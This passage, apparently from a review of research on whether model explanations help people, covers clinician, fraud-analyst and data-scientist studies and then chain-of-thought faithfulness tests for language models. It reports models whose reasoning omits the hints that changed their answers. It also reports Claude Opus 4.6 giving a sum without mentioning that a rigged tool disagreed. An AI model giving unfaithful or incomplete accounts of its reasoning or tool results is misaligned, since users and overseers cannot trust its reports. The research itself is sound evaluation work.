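| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without a model, which was 73%. Heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

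The researchers meant the faults to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they expected clinicians to see the model focusing on the wrong areas and stop relying on it. Jabbour thinks this failed partly because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Nothing in a heatmap over the collarbones refers to age, so the clinician has to know that the colours show what influenced the prediction, infer that the model is responding to bone density, and discard the prediction.

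The design may have made this harder. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, mixed with accurate ones, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. They could also reach a diagnosis without looking at the heatmap. Most of the harm came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, and a confident prediction of pneumonia could easily cause this whatever the heatmap showed. The experiment was also an online survey, and clinicians on a ward might be more careful or more rushed.

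### Comparing many cases

Sixt and colleagues had participants look for biases in a network that classified abstract animals made of blocks, giving them 50 images at once. The two species differed in the position of their legs, but the network had also learned to rely on colour and, to a lesser degree, on the shape of the blocks. Background and posture had no consistent effect on its predictions.

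One group saw images sorted by the network's output, with no other explanation. A second group saw counterfactuals, which were rows of images that changed gradually from one predicted species to the other. A third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in groups of example images. All three groups then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage who were right among the 192 people who passed the checks.

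| Attribute | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also caused false alarms about the background, which changed very slightly along each row. Overall, they were not significantly better than the sorted images. People shown concepts did worse than guessing. As with the maps of foxes, highlighting the animal could not show whether its colour, shape or posture mattered. People also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. Whichever explanation they saw, many of those who missed the colour bias had reasoned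 that one blue animal of each species was enough to rule colour out.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a similar approach in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit five systems that detect skin cancer, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generative model made one version that the system classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, independently compared thousands of these pairs and recorded the differences.

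They found that the systems relied on many of the signs that dermatologists use, such as dark pigment in the lesion, but also on unexpected cues in the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. To test the effect of pinkness, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 images. As the dermatologists' notes had suggested, pinker images made one system's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, so a change of lighting could alter a diagnosis.

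This is the strongest positive result with expert readers, but the audit had no comparison group. Dermatologists who saw only real photographs sorted by each system's output might have found some of the same cues, as the lay people in Sixt's experiment did. The researchers could confirm only the colour cue by direct editing, because they had no reliable way to change most of the others without changing something else.

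Programs can now do some of this comparing. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the segments of sound that explained a classifier's decisions, had language models describe them, and searched the descriptions for recurring themes. This reliably revealed planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. An engineer might dismiss laughter in one explanation, but would probably investigate if it appeared in hundreds.

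A recurring feature may still be harmless, so the next step is to test it. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text by examining cases where the suspected cue is present but points to the wrong answer. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of the Christian messages that contain the word "Posting" as atheist, but only 5% of those without it. The difference is evidence that the classifier relies on the word. *UNMASK* applies a statistical test to this difference before putting effort into generating counterfactuals.

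### Visibility, prior knowledge and expertise

Cues that people can see and name are the easiest to find. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. Anyone who reads that in a list of important features will see the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) discusses visible shortcuts in medical images, such as chest drains and surgical skin markings, but also traces of a patient's sex, age or race that people cannot readily see. A heatmap of such a trace may cover the lungs and look normal.

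Participants can have partial prior knowledge of what to look for. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants learned about the wolf classifier that relied on snow, then marked suspicious concepts in models designed to be interpretable. For one model, the researchers had already added possible spurious concepts to the list, so participants only had to recognise a bad concept, which is easier than thinking of one. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) cites earlier work with concept explanations, in which human-guided pruning of a biased model worked better than random pruning and almost as well as fine-tuning.

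Jabbour's clinicians were misled despite their expertise. Lay people in Sixt's experiment found most of the biases after a few minutes of training, but an expert may still be needed to decide whether a system's reliance on a cue is a fault. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin are not part of any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor, so a lay reader could notice that a system relies on the spots without knowing whether it should.

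Seeing many cases together seems to matter more than expertise, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to see one case or many while keeping everything else the same. The dermatologists had thousands of pairs, but they also had counterfactuals, plenty of time and the sole task of auditing the systems. Engineers who validate a bank's credit model have similar advantages. A loan officer who reads one SHAP explanation at a time is more like Jabbour's clinicians, and is unlikely to catch a fault that the engineers missed.

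## Field studies and interviews with professionals

Experiments with professionals doing their real work are the most direct test of whether explanations help them, but they are rare because professionals have little time to take part. For example, fraud analysts decide whether online purchases should go through, often after seeing a model's risk score. Researchers can show them an explanation with the score and count their mistakes, because the retailer eventually learns which purchases were fraudulent.

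### Three fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past purchases from an online retailer whose model automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones. They saw only the purchases in between, where the model was uncertain. The researchers selected 1,300 of these so that half were fraudulent.

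The analysts judged 200 purchases from the purchase details alone, then another 200 with the model's score added. Finally, they judged 300 with each of three explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the model's decision trees and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the branches that use it. Every explanation listed the six features with the largest credits, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

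| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

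The score made the analysts faster, but they were barely more accurate than a coin toss. Their accuracy was six to nine points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the gain was not statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. All the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have caused some of the differences.

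### The same analysts with less fraud

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and model. Their paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, lists the assumptions they changed to make the test more like ordinary work.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
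| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analyst's choices | approve or decline | approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | accuracy and time | lost revenue and time |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Fake explanations | none | two kinds |

One kind of fake explanation listed features chosen at random. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

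The new measure, Percent Dollar Regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the researchers' estimates filled in, it is

PDR = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

where B is the value of the legitimate purchases the analysts block, F is the value of the fraudulent purchases they approve, and L is the value of all the legitimate purchases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues based these weights on the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. They valued a legitimate $100 purchase at $400, because they expected the customer to spend another $300 later. They estimated that blocking it costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the later $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 50% is a guess, because the data did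 not show how often customers paid another way after their card was declined.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
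| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Most of the 28 seconds saved came from passing fewer purchases to a senior analyst, because the researchers added ten minutes for each purchase passed on.

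None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The analysts did about as well with fake explanations as with real ones.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They recognised the fake explanations as poor and were less confident with them, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

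### How the measure changes the result

In the second experiment, analysts using LIME were the most accurate but lost the most revenue. They blocked fewer legitimate purchases but missed more fraud than with the score alone. This improved their accuracy because legitimate purchases were much more common, but it cost the retailer money because missed fraud was more expensive. These differences could be due to chance, but a company that chose an explanation by accuracy or by its analysts' confidence would have picked LIME.

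Accuracy is a particularly poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every purchase would catch no fraud but would still be 85% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in any condition of the experiment. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue.

The share of fraud in the sample matters too. The next table shows what would have happened at the real fraud rate of 15%, assuming that the analysts' error rates stayed the same as in the first experiment and every purchase had the same value.

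| Information shown | Accuracy at 50% fraud (reported) | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Revenue lost at 15% fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase details | 62% | 77% | 11.6% |
| Details and score | 51% | 72% | 13.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 80% | 11.7% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 79% | 11.5% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 78% | 12.4% |

When half of the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. At the real fraud rate, the same error rates would make them more accurate with any of the three explanations than without help. If the retailer cared about revenue, the purchase details alone, LIME and SHAP would perform almost equally well.

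In practice the error rates would probably change. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve most purchases, which works badly when half of them are fraudulent. This may partly explain why the analysts did so poorly in the first experiment.

The two experiments differ mainly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by 6 in the second. Neither found that explanations gave a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless call their conclusions drastically different from the earlier ones, and they incorrectly describe the first experiment as finding a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

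### What three analysts can show

Both experiments tested the same three analysts on one retailer's purchases. The researchers randomly assigned purchases to conditions, so they could compare conditions for these analysts. The results may not apply to less experienced analysts or to loan officers. The model's confidence was also low for nearly all of these cases, and explanations might help more when the model is wrong but its confidence is high.

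The second experiment could easily have missed a harmful effect because each condition included only about 75 fraudulent purchases. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real explanations. A drop of that size would matter to a retailer, but it is not statistically significant.

The order of the conditions makes the extra time harder to interpret. The analysts saw SHAP explanations first and fake ones last, so by the end the analysts may have learned to skip explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described double-checking the explanations, and another stopped using them when they made no sense. The analysts also didn't receive the feedback on their decisions that they would get in their normal work, and that feedback might have taught them when to rely on an explanation.

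They suggested making explanations easier to use by showing how accurate an explanation had been for earlier purchases and by putting the important details in one window so that they would not have to scroll.

To show that explanations help, a study needs to compare people's performance with predictions and explanations to their performance with predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthesiologists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. All of the improvement could have come from the predictions.

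### Matching papers to reviewers

In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University tested what could help people choose a suitable reviewer for a scientific paper. Conference organisers often use a model that scores how closely each candidate's publications match the paper, then make the final choice themselves. The participants were 271 people recruited online, so the study is weaker evidence about professionals than the fraud experiments.

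The participants did a simplified version of the task. They read a summary of a news story and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it described. Beside each article was a similarity score from a language model. In 12 of the 16 questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. The highest-scoring article was the right one in only a third of these hard questions.

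Some participants also saw highlights in the articles. SHAP highlighted words that raised or lowered the similarity score. A summarisation program highlighted three key sentences. A third tool, which the researchers designed for this task, compared the texts directly and highlighted the article sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary.

On the hard questions, people with no highlights were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP and 36.7% with the summarisation program, only slightly better than guessing among three articles. It rose to 58.6% with the better of two versions of the specially designed tool, and people with that version took 33 seconds to answer instead of 42.

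One question shows why SHAP did not help. The summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and only the right article mentioned that river levels had risen. The tool designed for the task visibly highlighted this detail, but SHAP did not. People needed to find what distinguished the articles, and even a perfect SHAP explanation would only show what affected the model's score.

The task suited the new tool unusually well. When several articles matched a summary, the researchers added a detail to the summary that appeared only in the right article, and a tool that looks up each sentence is likely to find that detail. Matching reviewers to papers is different, because a reviewer's suitability rarely depends on one sentence.

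Most people in every group with highlights called them helpful, including those whose accuracy suffered. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on both this project and the second fraud experiment, write in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that standard explanations made people more confident. The fraud experiment is better evidence for this than the matching experiment, because the analysts rated their confidence in every condition. The matching experiment does not quite show it, because people without highlights could not rate how helpful highlights were.

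Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations before asking professionals to test them. An engineer trains a second model to make the professional's decision from the same information, including the explanation. If the explanation does not improve the second model's decisions, it probably contains little that would help a person. This method's results agreed with the negative results for the fraud analysts. But an explanation that passes still needs to be tested with people, because a model can use patterns that no analyst would notice.

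### Who reads explanations at work

Interviews can show who uses explanations and why. They are less reliable for judging whether explanations help, since the fraud analysts felt more certain but did not make better decisions.

Bhatt and colleagues found that the main readers of explanations were the engineers and data scientists who built the models. Engineers were the readers in five of the eight deployed uses their paper describes, and none was for the people affected by the decisions. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), the report of a follow-up workshop, likewise describes explanations as a tool for developers to debug models rather than a source of transparency for outsiders.

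Organisations often judged explanations by whether they matched an expert's view, which measures how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithfully it describes the model. In one case, risk analysts at financial institutions reviewed Shapley values before a credit model's launch to check that the model used the features a person would use. The organisation that supplied the explanations found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition.

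Disagreement with an expert can still help engineers find a fault. One organisation built a system to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heatmaps showed that it relied on the mouth instead. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the system had learned to detect smiles. But the engineers had to inspect the heatmaps one video at a time. They could not usefully average them over 100 million frames, because the same pixel shows a different part of the face in different frames.

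An insurance company had less success ranking training examples by their influence. It hoped to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, but the method kept selecting the same few highly unusual drivers regardless of the customer. The method was also too slow to use with customers.

These organisations are probably not typical. Most of those already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation software, led the interviews with data scientists who were not using explanations yet. Other organisations may use explanations less, or only to satisfy a requirement. Even among those interviewed, one researcher felt that managers strongly promoted explanations and that providing them sometimes became a formality.

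### Data scientists who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists understand the output of interpretability tools. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes from US census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and is meant to be readable without a post-hoc explanation.

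The researchers based the test on six problems data scientists face in their work. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38.

Only 4 of the 11 questioned the jump, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion. One participant who noticed it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP partly because it was popular and publicly available.

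Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Participants who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. Participants with more experience read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment.

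The survey overstates the danger in one respect, because participants had no real model to release and could not run their own tests, which several said they would want to do first. But the 11 data scientists had the data and a working model, and most of them still missed the false ages.

### When explanations disagree

Engineers also have to choose between attribution methods, which often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

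The participants cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the amounts of credit that different methods gave to features were not directly comparable. One participant had seen two explanations of a refused loan, and bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first but against it in the second. The participant would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation, so whether the prediction seemed trustworthy depended on which method the data scientist believed.

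In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicted reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose a version of SHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0% of the comparisons that included that method. The reasons they usually gave were the method's general reputation or theory, its popularity for tabular data, or how well the explanation matched their intuition.

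Engineers who intuitively choose the explanation that looks more sensible can miss a fault. For example, one participant noticed that the gradient multiplied by the input assigned importance only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data.

Fourteen participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. Only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is 12 people out of 14.

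This is surprising, given that Bhatt and colleagues recorded a computed criterion for every deployed use they listed. An organisation may have an official measure that its data scientists rarely consult when two explanations conflict. Both samples are also small, so the two studies may have reached different kinds of people.

### Monitoring teams in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that teams responsible for live models still struggle to understand them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review from November, lists opaque model behaviour among the challenges practitioners report, along with connecting monitoring tools to existing systems and deciding how much to involve people.

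Many teams may lack the basic monitoring that would tell them when to look at an explanation. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites earlier research in which most deployed models had no monitoring and teams that did monitor mainly watched the inputs. In another study it cites, 13 practitioners wanted meaningful alerts that would not overwhelm them and complained that drift detection was unreliable.

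Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* on what information teams record and how they use it to find faults and explain a decline in performance. They emphasise that machine learning systems usually fail by making wrong decisions rather than by crashing, so a team may not notice that there is a failure to explain.

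Engineers therefore still seem to have trouble understanding the models they run. It is less clear whether they misread explanations as often as in 2020, because the newer studies collected practitioners' accounts of their work and did not test the practitioners on a faulty model.

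## Explanations of language models in use

A feature attribution for a credit-scoring model divides one score among a few dozen input fields. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate output. Explaining a 1,000-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt would therefore take two million attribution values, not counting the effect of earlier parts of the answer on later ones. Averaging these values over the answer gives one value per prompt token, which might show that the model drew on the third clause of a contract but not how it interpreted the clause.

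Crediting each word separately also leaves out relationships between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a University of Copenhagen thesis, gives the example of a fact-check that depends on the same name appearing in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting pairs of words can show the match, but it multiplies the number of credits again.

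Agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps, are harder still to explain this way. An agent may delete the wrong file because it misread a search result forty steps earlier, but an attribution for the delete command might highlight only the agent's latest message. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of reasoning (reported in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

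Developers therefore rely more on explanations in ordinary language. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A user can also ask a model to explain its answer, and a second model can translate the first one's internal activity into text. The translation is a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense, but written reasoning comes before the answer and can change it. As with the texts about electricity forecasts, fluent wording doesn't show that any of these explanations is faithful.

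### Hints that change the answer

One way to test written reasoning is to influence the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. Longterm Wiki cites a 2025 result of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

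Some later figures are much higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 99.3% of its reasoning and 79.9% of its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 95.5% and 72.5%. No other model in the study acknowledged hints fairly consistently in both places. But these rates depend on how acknowledgements are identified. Across all the models, faithfulness was 69.7% when judged by Claude Sonnet and 82.6% when measured by a keyword search combined with another model. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models was stable, so the test is better for comparing models under one judge than for comparing rates from different studies.

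*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A reader would have found the hint in about 88% of these cases with access to the reasoning, compared with 33% from the answer alone. The 88% may be too high because the study looked for keywords. A model that writes "the professor says C, but I will work it out myself" and then chooses C has mentioned the hint without stating that it affected the answer.

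The test can also be too harsh. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. If a model would pick C in 10% of runs without the hint, then the hint did not cause some of its C answers, and the reasoning for those answers correctly omits it. Repeating the question without the hint would measure this rate.

Testers can check a model's explanation of its own answer in a similar way, by changing the fact given as the reason. If the explanation for a refused loan is that the applicant's income was below £30,000, they can raise the income to £31,000 and run the model again. A second refusal would be evidence against the explanation, though the applicant might also have failed for another reason.

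An account can also mislead by leaving something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to compute a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have wrongly assumed that the figure came from the tool.

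### Altering the reasoning

A hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. Other, broader tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six scores from these broader tests, including two that do not change the text of the reasoning. It excludes hint tests because their results are so sensitive to how researchers identify an acknowledgement of the hint.

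| Score | What the tester does | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | cuts the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | puts an error in one step and lets the model continue | answer changes |
| Filler | replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols | answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the first part and lets the model continue | answer stays the same |
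| Unlearning | makes the model forget the knowledge used in one step | answer changes |
| SHAP consistency | compares the credits of the input words for the reasoning with their credits for the answer | credits match |

The first four scores measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. If a model gives option D a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning and 0.4 after the tester cuts the reasoning short, the early answering score is 0.5. The ideal paraphrasing score is 0. One version of the unlearning score is the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when the tester removes them from the model's knowledge, so one step out of four gives 0.25.

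Accurate reasoning can still get a low score. A model that has memorized the capital of France will give the same answer however badly a tester damages its reasoning, even if the reasoning accurately describes how it retrieved the fact. A model may also correct an inserted mistake, which gives the same score as answering without using the reasoning.

### Training towards one score

If all these scores measured the same quality, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with the FaithMATE framework. A model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers used one score to pick the most and least faithful chains. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one, and measured the change in every score.

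The experiments used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, and LogiQA, a test of logic. The table counts how often training towards one score improved another. "Text-altering" refers to the first four scores above.

| Trained towards | Measured on | Cases that improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
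| A text-altering score | another text-altering score, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A text-altering score | another text-altering score, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| A text-altering score | unlearning, both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | text-altering scores and SHAP consistency, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | text-altering scores and SHAP consistency, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

Training improved 45 of the 72 scores, which is a weak result because about 36 would have improved if the scores had moved at random. Training towards the mistake score improved the other text-altering scores in 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA and 14 of 18 on LogiQA. It also made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases across the two datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two scores conflict because the mistake score rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning, while the paraphrasing score rewards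 it for staying the same when only the wording changes.

The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 when the researchers trained a model to prefer the better chain and 0.013 when they trained it to imitate that chain, so some of the improvements in the table may be noise.

Combining models produced larger gains and a clearer conflict between measures. For Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, the researchers merged one model trained towards the early answering measure with another trained towards the filler measure. The early answering score rose from 0.121 to 0.376, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040. A developer who reported only the early answering score could claim that faithfulness had tripled without disclosing the worse paraphrasing score.

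Sun and colleagues regard unlearning as the most dependable training target, but it is hard to apply to mathematics and code, where making a model forget a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated calculations. Every score in the comparison also relied on multiple-choice answers. When an agent writes a program, there is no option letter whose probability a tester can track, so the tests are least developed for agents, where the need is greatest.

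### Explanations beside the evidence

None of these tests shows whether the text helps the person who reads it. Sun's thesis and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) both report an experiment on this question. The researchers asked 208 people to decide whether to use a language model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, had judged each of eight claims using evidence from two documents, and the researchers had chosen the claims so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

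Every participant saw the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and buttons that opened the two documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed with or conflicted with the claim. The control group's "explanation" only restated the verdict and the percentage. The row for correct choices below includes both using a right verdict and declining a wrong one.

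| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Correct choices | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The two kinds of explanation did about equally well, though the researchers had expected the uncertainty explanations to work best. Neither kind significantly changed how often people relied on the model. People rated both as more helpful than the control text, and the explanations may have saved some reading, since fewer people in those groups opened all the documents. As with the fraud analysts, higher ratings did not come with better decisions.

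The documents supplied as evidence may have made the explanations unnecessary. In a pilot version, people had to judge whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the model's output. In the final experiment, people reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much explanations would matter to people who have nothing to check them against. People who trusted the model more also tended to use the documents less, which suggests that documents may be least helpful to the users most likely to accept a wrong verdict.

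### Translating internal activity into text

A language model may not write down everything that influences it. When it processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models. One takes the activation and writes the description, and the other attempts to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers trained both models to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. They scored it with a measure like R², where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than the average activation. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summarising text, and further training raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

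The reconstruction score is computed, and a description can score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly argues that a description can allow successful reconstruction without capturing what the model itself is sensitive to.

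Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this concern. They checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, although the copies kept improving. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. For example, a description might correctly place a text in Korean history but name a source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers could check all these claims against the text, but they had no such record for claims about what the model was thinking.

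They tested some of those claims by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the output, but it does not show that everything else in the description is true.

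*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce invented details. It first reconstructs the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from, which makes errors about the input easier to find. However, the model being explained may have read a sentence without using it. Another tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as an early result, that an improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

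### Detecting that a model suspects a test

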